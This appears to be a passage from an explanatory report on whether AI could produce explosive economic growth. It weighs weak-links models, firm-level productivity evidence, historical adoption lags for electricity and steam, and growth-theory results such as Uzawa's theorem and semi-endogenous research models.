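In Jones's best-known illustration, AI could replace all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs, and raise GDP by only 19 percent. Conversable Economist reports this figure without giving the elasticity, s, but the formula gives 19 percent only when s is 0.2. If s were 0.5, the same change would double output. In slides from May 2026, Jones also says that infinite software would make Americans just 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of GDP. That figure fits an s of 0.5, and the gain would be a quarter as large if s were 0.2.

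The formula also leaves out a potentially large gain, because it holds b fixed. If AI did half of all work at no cost, the people and machines that used to do it could move to the other half. If they were just as good at the remaining tasks, b would double, which would double total output on top of the gain from the formula. With s at 0.2, the total gain would be 138 percent instead of 19. Spread over 20 years, that adds about 4.4 percentage points a year to growth. Few accountants would be equally good nurses or roofers, so the realistic gain is between 19 and 138 percent. Even a 138 percent gain would happen only once, and it would produce explosive growth only if the whole change took place within about four years.

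Jones and Tonetti set s at 0.3, based on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. In their model that elasticity can't be lower than s, so the studies' estimates are upper limits on s. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, while two recent papers found values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates are consistent with an s of 0.2, but they don't rule out 0.5.

Their other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Instead, firms used vastly more computing but spent a smaller share on it, as happens when s is below one. An s below one also explains why computers' share of the economy did not keep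 growing after 2000, which the small-share explanation did not.

### AI in the productivity statistics

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best survey evidence on AI and productivity. It reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, but 89 percent of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29 percent, or about 0.1 percent a year.

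The same executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected about 2.3 percent. Even the American figure is less than 0.8 percentage points a year, which would be a welcome improvement for a rich country but far short of explosive growth.

The survey has limits. Executives chose from five broad answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted every gain above 5 percent as 7.5 percent, so a firm that had doubled its productivity would barely raise the average. The survey also could not include firms that don't exist yet. People may also misjudge what AI does for them. Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), a sceptical blog post that treats the survey as a repeat of Solow's paradox, describes a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower while they believed they were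 20 percent faster. That trial dates from 2025 and involved only 16 programmers, but it's a reason not to rely on impressions alone.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

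| Stage of software production | Level after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Programmers wrote far more code with AI, but people still had to review it, combine it and decide when it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is 0.25, close to the values Jones uses for the whole economy. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

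This is the most direct evidence so far that weak links limit the gains from AI. But it comes from one industry, and the data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit. The researchers did not assign the tools at random, although they found no sign that adopters were pulling ahead beforehand. Their estimate also describes tools that still needed human reviewers. A tool that could reliably review and release software would remove the bottleneck, and the past ratio of code to releases would then be a poor guide to future releases.

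The official US figures have improved. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports, from preliminary government data, that output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent between July and September 2026. Quarterly rates are erratic, and the same release revised the previous quarter's growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Growth over the full year was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). Later in November, the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, so the productivity figure will probably rise too.

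Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain all of that improvement, because the period starts three years before ChatGPT came out. Productivity growth is also still slower than in the computer surge. Some of AI's current effect on GDP is spending on AI. Building a data centre raises GDP whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that business spending on equipment grew at an annualised rate of 21.8 percent in the third quarter.

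These numbers are still weak evidence for either camp. A takeoff modeler can say that firms are still at the bottom of the J-curve, and slow growth in the early 1990s was a poor guide to the following decade. But the theory includes no estimate of how long the dip should last, so modelers can use it to excuse disappointing figures for years. Modest growth is weak evidence for the sceptics' view too, because they expect it both from an AI that will always need people and from one that will need them for only a few more years.

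### Machines that help and machines that replace

Takeoff modelers reply that computers are the wrong comparison because they helped workers, while the AI the modelers have in mind would replace workers. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu adds that labour earns 65 to 70 percent of world output, so automating it should have a massive effect. The weak-links formula supports him at the limit. Output grows without bound as x approaches 1, whatever the value of s, because no weak links remain.

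Jones and Tonetti argue that machines have been replacing people all along. A combine harvester does the work of dozens of farm workers, and software took over most of the work of typists and travel agents. In their model, a machine that automates a task replaces workers in that task completely. They estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, total factor productivity in the private business sector would have grown 87 percent less by 2023. Replacing workers was therefore the main source of productivity growth, but it didn't make growth explosive, because people remained essential for other tasks.

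The 87 percent figure is uncertain because nobody has a good record of when each task became automated. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to reconstruct one, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their broader point does not depend on the exact number. Past machines did replace workers, and the takeoff modelers' distinction holds only for an AI that can take over nearly everything.

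Most of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines will be able to do the last tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the divide largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones, criticising him for assuming that machines will keep taking over about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the historical rate. At that rate, half of today's human tasks would still need people in 34 years. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent because a more general AI would take over tasks much faster.

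The historical rate comes from machines mostly designed for one task at a time, so it may well be too slow for an AI that can learn many jobs. But a general AI would still have to do the hardest tasks well, including physical ones, before the formula's large gains appeared. At an elasticity of 0.2, making 90 percent of tasks free raises output by only 78 percent if nobody moves to the remaining work.

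One sign that AI was departing from the pattern of earlier computers would be a sustained rise in the share of income going to computing, as firms used it for work they used to pay people to do. Labour's share of income would also fall, and in the third quarter of 2026 it reached 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. But it has been falling since about 2000, long before AI could replace many workers, so the decline alone is weak evidence of AI's effect.

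## How long do new technologies take to change an economy?

Major new technologies have usually taken decades to change an economy. Most people and firms start using them long after their invention, and then need more years to learn to use them well. Many economists expect the same of AI. If its benefits arrive over several decades, even very large benefits would add only a few percentage points a year to growth.

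### Adoption lags

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, electricity, computers and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, a delay economists call the adoption lag.

Nobody recorded when each country adopted each technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from quantities such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of computers. In their model, a technology arrives as a series of improved versions. A country that has just started has only a few of them, so each new version raises use a lot. Decades later, one more version makes little difference. In simplified form,

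m = a + b × t + c × ln(t − T) + effects of national income

Here m is the logarithm of use in year t, and T is the year of adoption. The third term rises ten times as fast five years after adoption as 50 years after, so a steep curve suggests recent adoption. Comin and Hobijn estimated b and c from American data and assumed the same values held everywhere. They then found the T that best fitted each country's curve. For steam and motor ships, which they date from a 1788 patent, they estimated adoption in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

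For nearly a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method dated adoption to more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn discarded these implausible estimates. They suspect that leaving these cases out makes poor countries' lags look too short.

The table uses a 2008 draft of the paper, in which the average lag was 47 years. The American lags are calculated from the draft's figures for how far ahead of the average the United States was.

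| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag | US lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 25 years |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 years | 57 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years | 20 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 years | 15 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 8 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years | 5 years |

The American lag averages about 21 years across all 15 technologies. The 45-year figure is therefore a poor guide to lags in the most technologically advanced economies, where AI would presumably have its first large effects.

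Newer technologies have also spread faster. A technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years to reach the average country. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it did not begin with computers. Comin and Hobijn note that it can't continue forever. Extending the trend gives a lag of zero for technologies invented around 2005.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the analysis to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2026. They found an average lag of 41 years, but only six years for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. The 4G figure makes adoption look faster than it was, because it counts everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. Some other recent technologies had much longer lags, including electric cars at 37 years and solar power at 56.

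Those two lags depend heavily on which event counts as the invention. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, long before solar panels were cheap enough for most uses. Similarly, AI's lag is very short if the invention was ChatGPT in 2022, but more than 60 years if it was the first neural networks of the 1950s.

### Why factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity

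People can use a technology for decades before it raises output much. The economic historian Paul David (1990) made this argument about electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, when other economists were puzzled that computers were taking so long to raise output. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. In 1899, only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines. The motors' share took about two more decades to reach half.

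*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what had to change inside the factories. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, whatever order the work required. The whole system turned all day, even when only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop an entire room.

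At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. From the 1890s, some gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which let them switch off the groups they weren't using. This typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal. But energy was at most about 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was worth less than 1 percent of total costs.

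The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own small motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved steadily through the plant instead of back and forth. Without overhead shafts, they could install travelling cranes and put up lighter buildings, usually of one storey. Workers could alter one department without stopping the others. According to reports that a Columbia University professor collected from manufacturers in 1901, output often rose by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

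Engineers knew about the gains by 1901, but most factories did not realise them until the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner who had paid for a multi-storey building full of shafts had little reason to abandon it. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914, and firms then built new plants because the 1920s were prosperous. Even so, Devine heard of a shoe factory in Maine that still used a line shaft in 1962.

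The gains were large when they arrived. Devine's figures show that American manufacturers increased output by 64 percent between 1919 and 1929 while using 8 percent more capital and 5 percent fewer hours of work. David and Wright put total factor productivity growth in manufacturing at more than 5 percent a year in that decade, after about 30 years below 1 percent. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

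Electricity probably wasn't the only cause of the boom. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped push real hourly wages in industry 50 to 70 percent above their level a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. The boom also had much less effect on the rest of the economy. TFP in the whole private sector rose by 22 percent over the decade, or about 2 percent a year.

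### Steam took even longer

In 2004, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam power, including railways and steamships, had contributed to the growth of British labour productivity.

| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam made its largest contribution to the economy about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines were few and burned a lot of coal. The historian John Kanefsky estimated that British steam engines supplied about 35,000 horsepower in 1800, less than a third as much as water wheels did. Steam became important to the whole economy after engineers built railways and more efficient high-pressure engines.

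Even at its peak, steam added less than half a percentage point a year to growth. Crafts found that computers had contributed more, and much sooner. This supports the view that economies have become better at using new technologies.

### What delay does to growth rates

If a technology eventually multiplies output by M, and the gain arrives evenly over N years, it adds

g = ln M / N

to the yearly growth rate, with growth compounding continuously. A technology that doubles output adds about 6.9 percentage points a year if the gain takes 10 years to arrive, but only 1.5 points if it takes 45.

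| Eventual effect on output | Gain arrives over 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | 3.6 points | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 2 times | 13.9 points | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 46 points | 23 | 11.5 | 5.1 |

Gains rarely arrive so evenly, because the share of people using a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If that share takes 45 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, a technology that doubles output adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth in the fastest year, so the uneven pace makes little difference.

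A long adoption lag delays the gains from a technology but does not necessarily spread them over a longer period. In Comin and Hobijn's model, each extra year of lag makes a country about 2 percent poorer, but a constant lag has no effect on its long-run growth rate. If every country adopted a technology on the same day, 45 years after its invention, the boom would come late but would be as fast as if they had adopted it immediately. Growth is slower when adoption is spread out, as it was for ships, which reached Nigeria almost 150 years after the United States.

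Suppose world output would grow by 3 percent a year without AI. If AI doubled output relative to that path, the gain would have to arrive within about three years to push growth above 30 percent a year. A tenfold gain would have to arrive within about ten years. If the gains took 45 years, AI would have to multiply output by about 35,000.

### How fast is AI spreading?

Individuals have taken up AI unusually quickly. In August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Three years after the first IBM personal computer came out, only about 20 percent of people used a PC. But chatbot users already owned the phones and computers they needed. People used AI for only about 6 percent of their working hours in 2025, so a count of users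 greatly overstates how much work AI was doing.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, about 9 percent said in mid-2025 that they had used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau then widened the question from producing goods and services to any part of the business, which raised the figure even though firms' behavior hadn't changed. On the wider question, use rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). The 69 percent in the executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues is much higher, probably in part because the Census Bureau counts every business equally and most are small.

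If AI use kept rising by 6 percentage points a year, about 80 percent of American firms would use it in ten years. Electric motors took twice as long to go from 25 to 78 percent of factory power. The comparison favours AI, though, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot for help in the last week.

Large companies are further along, but their profits don't show much change. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

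This resembles the years when factory owners attached electric motors to old shafts. Profits are an imperfect measure of productivity, though, because if all the firms in an industry cut their costs, competition can lead them to pass the savings to customers, leaving profits unchanged.

### Would AI workers need reorganised firms?

Takeoff modelers expect AI that replaces workers to spread faster than these tools have, because a firm has to redesign its work around a new tool but already knows how to take on a new employee. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "drop-in remote workers" that would join a company much as a human remote worker does. He expected them to cause a sudden jump in AI's economic value, because firms would skip much of the work of integrating earlier, weaker systems.

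Economies can absorb new workers quickly. In 1980, refugees from Cuba increased Miami's workforce by about 7 percent within months. The economist David Card found almost no effect on the wages or employment of the city's other less-skilled workers, although later researchers have disputed his result for wages. Explosive growth would be a far larger shock. In the standard equation that Erdil and Besiroglu use, the workforce would have to grow by about 45 percent a year to raise output by 30 percent a year if capital and TFP did not change.

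AI might also do the reorganising. People had to work out how to lay out an electrified factory or run a firm with computers. If people who can do this well are scarce, a large supply of AI managers and engineers would shorten this stage. New companies could organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones, as new factories often adopted electric drive before old ones did.

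World growth could also take off without every firm adopting AI. Suppose an AI-run group of industries made its own chips, robots and power stations. If the group began at 1 percent of world output and doubled every year, while everything else grew by 3 percent a year, world growth would pass 30 percent in the seventh year. This calculation assumes that the group's products keep their value as they become abundant. Computers lost value as they became abundant, which is partly why their rapid improvement added so little to total growth.

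### What could still slow AI down?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and institutions will continue to set the pace of change, however quickly AI's abilities improve. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because firms and regulators need time to find out how a system behaves in practice. For example, a program that many hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it independently in 2021.

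Liability can slow adoption even when an AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. A hospital that lets software choose treatments may have to pay for the software's errors, so it has a reason to keep doctors checking every decision, which limits the work to the doctors' speed. Regulation also adds delays. A new medicine has to go through clinical trials, and a disease that takes five years to progress will take about that long to study, even if an AI designed the drug.

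Physical capital is also slow to change. AI could design a better factory in a day, but the owner would still have to decide whether to replace one that works, and builders would still have to put up the new one. In the United States, a long-distance power line can take ten years to approve and build. Cheap AI labour could make new plants much more profitable, which could persuade owners to replace old ones sooner, as falling electricity prices did. Robots could eventually speed up construction, but building the robots would take time too.

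These obstacles are much weaker in some parts of the economy than in others. A software company can replace its bookkeeping system without running a clinical trial or waiting for a new power line. A country with looser rules could also move first, and its success would put pressure on others to follow. But large parts of the economy, such as health care, housing and energy, face most of the obstacles at once. Slow adoption there could make them weak links that hold back total growth.

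How much delays can limit growth also depends on how much AI could eventually add to output. If AI could double output, ordinary delays would rule out explosive growth, because the whole gain would have to arrive in about three years. A hundredfold gain could take almost 20 years to arrive, and growth would still be explosive. Electric motors took roughly that long to go from a quarter of American factory power to more than three-quarters.

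## What must a growth model assume to produce steady growth?

To produce steady growth, a growth model almost always needs either something that already grows at a constant rate or a parameter with exactly the right value. Economists have often built in one or the other because they wanted their models to reproduce the record of steady growth.

### Kaldor's facts

In 1961 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed six "stylized facts" as a starting point for growth models. By this he meant broad patterns that ignore the ups and downs of particular years. Five of them describe growth within a country:

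1. Output per worker grows at a steady rate.
2. Capital per worker also keeps growing.
3. The return on capital is steady.
4. The value of capital stays at a steady multiple of yearly output.
5. Capital and labour receive steady shares of income.

The sixth is that growth rates differ between countries, and many economists leave it out.

Kaldor's paper contained no data. It summarised what others had found about the world before 1950, as *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) points out. The 2019 paper adds that economists still treat consistency with Kaldor's facts as the minimum requirement for a credible growth model.

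Herrendorf and colleagues found that most of the facts held roughly for the United States and Britain after 1947. American capital was worth about 2.89 times yearly output and earned a gross return of about 11.1 percent. Multiplying the two gives capital's share of income, 32 percent, which leaves 68 percent for labour, so any two of the last three facts imply the third. But productivity growth has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, labour's share has fallen in the United States since 1990, and rising house prices have pushed up the ratio of capital to output in Britain. The study left out France, Germany, Italy and Japan because their long postwar recoveries made them poor candidates for balanced growth.

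A model that matches the five facts has a balanced growth path, on which output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates. Economists look for such a path partly because it fits the facts and partly because it makes a model much easier to solve. It also rules out some strange long-run results. For example, if the ratio of capital to output grew by 1 percent a year, it would rise from 2.89 to about 13 in 150 years, and nothing like that has happened.

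### The Solow model

The growth models of the 1940s, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, had trouble producing steady growth. Suppose people invest 12 percent of output, and every unit of yearly output requires four units of capital. Capital and output then grow by 3 percent a year. If the workforce and its productivity together grow by 4 percent, unemployment rises year after year. If they grow by only 2 percent, firms run out of workers. Steady growth requires the two rates to be equal, but nothing in the model makes them so.

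In 1956 Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, called this a knife-edge and traced it to the assumption that firms need capital and labour in fixed proportions. He let firms substitute one for the other. With the weights used earlier for labour and capital, his model is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Suppose technology (A) and the number of workers (L) stay fixed. Each year, people invest 20 percent of output and 5 percent of the capital wears out.

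| Capital per worker | Output per worker | New investment | Capital wearing out | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 1.52 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.8% |
| 7.25 | 1.81 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because the same workers have to run all of them, but it wears out just as fast. Eventually all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops.

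Saving more postpones the end of growth but doesn't prevent it. If people invested 40 percent of output instead of 20, output per worker would eventually be about 35 percent higher, and then growth would stop again. If the workforce grew by 1 percent a year, total output would eventually grow by 1 percent a year too, but output per worker would still stop growing.

Lasting growth in output per worker has to come from technology. If TFP, the A in the equation, grows by 1.4 percent a year, output per worker eventually grows by 1.4 / 0.7 = 2 percent. The extra 0.6 points come from capital, which grows along with output. An algebra slip at this point in Solow's 1956 paper led him to conclude that capital would outgrow output forever. With the slip corrected, the two grow at the same rate, as Kaldor's fourth fact requires.

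The model does explain some of Kaldor's facts. If the workforce grows by 1 percent a year and output per worker by 2 percent, capital settles at 2.5 times output and earns a gross return of 12 percent. The model derives both numbers, which are not far from the American figures. But steady growth comes directly from the assumption that technology grows at a steady rate, and the constant shares of income come from the choice of equation.

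A growth model also needs suitable assumptions about households. Solow fixed the share of output that people save. Later versions let households choose how much to save, and economists commonly give them preferences that allow a balanced growth path. In the model that Herrendorf and colleagues describe, the household is equally willing to postpone consumption however rich it becomes, and it places no value on leisure. If people wanted to save less or work less as they got richer, the growth rate could drift even if technology improved at a constant rate.

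### Uzawa's theorem

In Solow's equation, it makes no difference whether better technology makes workers or machines more productive. This is because the equation is Cobb-Douglas, meaning that its elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly one. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that the difference matters a great deal for other equations.

Economists cite Uzawa's theorem constantly, but Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, could not find a clear statement of it anywhere, so they wrote one. It covers models in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and in which people build capital from output they don't consume. If such a model has a balanced growth path with rising output per worker, and capital and labour both keep constant shares of income, then along that path it must be possible to write output as

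Y = G(K, B × L)

Here G is a rule that turns the two inputs into output, and B is technology, which grows at the same rate as output per worker. Because B multiplies the number of workers, better technology has the same effect as adding workers. Economists call this labour-augmenting progress.

Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year. Capital must also grow by 3 percent, since people build it from a constant share of output. Output can keep growing at that rate only if the labour input does too. If the number of workers grows by 1 percent, technology has to supply the other 2, as though every 100 workers became 102 each year. If technology also made each machine more effective, the effective amount of capital would grow faster than 3 percent. With an elasticity below one, capital's share of income would then keep shrinking, contrary to Kaldor's fifth fact.

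Jones and Scrimgeour describe the theorem as very restrictive. Economists in the 1960s tried to explain why progress should take only this form but reached no clear answer.

The evidence seems to conflict with the assumption that technical progress raises only the productivity of labour. Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, note that equipment has been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods in the United States for at least half a century. This has the same effect as making capital more productive, because a given amount of saving buys more of it. Growth could still be steady if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas case), but most studies put it below one. A model with only these two inputs can't fit both findings and still have a balanced growth path.

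Casey and Horii resolve the conflict by adding inputs such as land and energy, which receive roughly 8 or 9 percent of US income. Capital can then become more productive along a balanced growth path, but only if its elasticity of substitution with at least one other input is exactly one. They think energy might meet this condition, though they call the existing evidence inconclusive. Their model still needs a special assumption, but it may be easier to defend than the one it replaces.

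Other economists have derived balanced growth in different ways. In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Ben Jones of Northwestern and Xiaojie Liu model an economy in which all progress takes place in machines. Some machines get better at tasks they already do, which tends to lower capital's share of income, while others take over tasks from workers, which tends to raise it. If the two effects balance, growth is steady and Uzawa's theorem holds. Irmen (2016), in *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem*, goes further and argues that the purely labour-augmenting progress found in such models is mainly an artifact of their mathematics. Uzawa's theorem correctly states what balanced growth requires, but it gives no reason to think that real technology will keep meeting the requirement.

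### What if technology builds on itself?

Solow's model doesn't explain why technology improves. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, describes the theory that he and others developed in the 1980s as an attempt to explain growth from within the economy, without relying on progress that arrives from outside. These economists had to decide how existing technology affects the discovery of new technology. A simple way to write this is

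growth rate of A = c × A^e

where c is a constant. If e is positive, each advance makes the next percentage gain easier. If e is negative, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder. If technology starts out growing at a rate g₀, its growth rate t years later is

g = g₀ / (1 − e × g₀ × t)

When e is positive, the denominator of this fraction falls to zero after 1/(e × g₀) years, and A becomes infinite. If initial growth g₀ is 2 percent, this takes 50 years when e is 1 and 500 years when e is 0.1.

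| Value of e | Growth at the start | After 50 years | After 150 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | Fades toward zero |
| −0.1 | 2% | 1.8% | 1.5% | Fades toward zero |
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | Stays at 2% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2.2% | 2.9% | Infinite after 500 years |
| 1 | 2% | Infinite | – | Infinite after 50 years |

The growth rate stays steady forever only if e is exactly zero. If e is −1, technology improves by the same amount every year, which is Philippon's additive growth.

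The historical record would clearly show an e of 1 by now, but it can't show that e is exactly zero. If e were 0.1 and growth today were 2 percent, growth 150 years ago would have been about 1.5 percent. That rise of half a percentage point would be hard to distinguish from noise, since Jones's tests could not exclude a change three times as large between two shorter periods. Economies with an e of 0 and 0.1 could therefore have nearly identical records so far and still diverge dramatically over the coming centuries.

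### Solow's complaint about knife-edges

The new growth theory began with Paul Romer's 1986 paper, which treated knowledge as a form of capital. When one firm invests in knowledge, others learn from it, so returns to knowledge across the whole economy need not diminish as returns to machines do. Romer was trying to explain more than steady growth. Davidson notes that the paper discussed the long-run acceleration of income per person in several developed countries. But many of the models that followed assumed exactly constant returns to capital, broadly defined to include skills and knowledge. In these models, doubling capital doubles output, so growth stays steady as long as people keep investing the same share of output.

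Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, objected that these models produce steady growth only if returns to capital are exactly constant. If returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually stops, and if they increase slightly, output becomes infinite at a finite date. In his example of increasing returns, 20 percent more capital raises output by a little more than 21 percent, a difference from constant returns that he thought might be too small to detect. He calculated that with such returns, a country like France or Germany that invested a tenth of its output would reach infinite output in about 200 years.

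This is the same arithmetic as before, with an e of 0.05 and capital initially growing by 10 percent a year. That growth rate is very high for a rich country because Solow assumed that capital is worth only one year's output. With the American ratio of capital to output, 2.89, the date would be almost 580 years away. But the exact date doesn't matter much to his argument. For it to be a million years away in his example, e would have to be about 0.00001. Solow wrote that anyone expecting returns to be that close to constant would have to "believe in the tooth fairy".

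Solow had made a similar complaint about Harrod and Domar in 1956, and it applies partly to his own model as well. An e of zero would produce a constant rate of technology growth, and his model avoids the knife-edge only by not explaining why the rate is constant. He accepted that this criticism was partly true, but replied that when technology comes from outside a model, its growth can speed up or slow down without contradicting the model.

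Other economists later showed that the problem was widespread. According to Davidson, Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models can produce constant exponential growth only if some parameter takes an exact value. Constant growth is still possible, because something in the real economy might hold the parameter at that value, as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. Economists would then have to identify the mechanism.

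### Romer's model of ideas

Solow was more hopeful about a second paper by Romer, from 1990, which modelled research directly. Its central point is that ideas are non-rival, meaning any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) gives the example of a carpenter who makes a right angle by building a triangle with sides of three, four and five units. Every carpenter in the world can use this method at the same time, but only one can use a particular tape measure.

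Non-rival ideas lead to increasing returns. A country that doubled its factories and workers could produce twice as much using the ideas it already had, and more than twice as much if it also had better ideas.

In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, R:

growth rate of A = c × R

A constant number of researchers produces steady growth, but only because A doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the equation for its growth rate, so e is again exactly zero. Solow thought economists had not justified this assumption. If each innovation raises productivity by 1 percent, more innovations a year mean permanently faster growth, but if each raises it by a fixed amount, more innovations a year make people richer without permanently raising the percentage growth rate. Solow said he didn't know which assumption was better, and that choosing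 the first amounted to assuming the conclusion.

The model also conflicts with the data on research effort. The number of researchers rose eightfold between 1950 and 1993. If technology growth had started at 2 percent and risen in proportion, it would have reached 16 percent.

### The semi-endogenous answer

In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a way to keep Romer's non-rival ideas without requiring e to be zero. His semi-endogenous theory allows ideas to get harder to find, as the research record suggests they do. Erdil and Besiroglu use this version of the research equation:

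growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is below one, doubling the researchers less than doubles their combined progress, for example because some duplicate each other's work. With a fixed number of researchers, growth would fade, as it does when e is negative.

Growth is steady when the number of researchers rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and A^φ grows at φ times the growth rate of technology. Setting these equal gives

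growth rate of A = (λ/φ) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/φ is the returns parameter. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for US TFP from the 2020 study by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4 = 1.28 percent a year. In the Solow model, output per worker then grows by about 1.8 percent a year once capital has caught up, which is close to the historical US rate.

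The economy also returns to this rate after a disturbance. Suppose λ is 1, which makes φ about 3.1, and technology is growing by 3 percent a year. Ideas then become about 9.4 percent harder to find each year, while the number of researchers grows by only 4 percent. Technology growth slows to about 2.8 percent the next year and keeps falling toward 1.28 percent. If growth starts at 1 percent, it gradually rises to 1.28 percent.

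Steady growth here does not require an exact value of φ. A returns parameter of 0.2 would give steady technology growth of 0.8 percent, and one of 0.5 would give 2 percent. A small change in the parameter causes a small change in the growth rate, whereas in the models Solow criticised, a small change leads to stagnation or infinite output.

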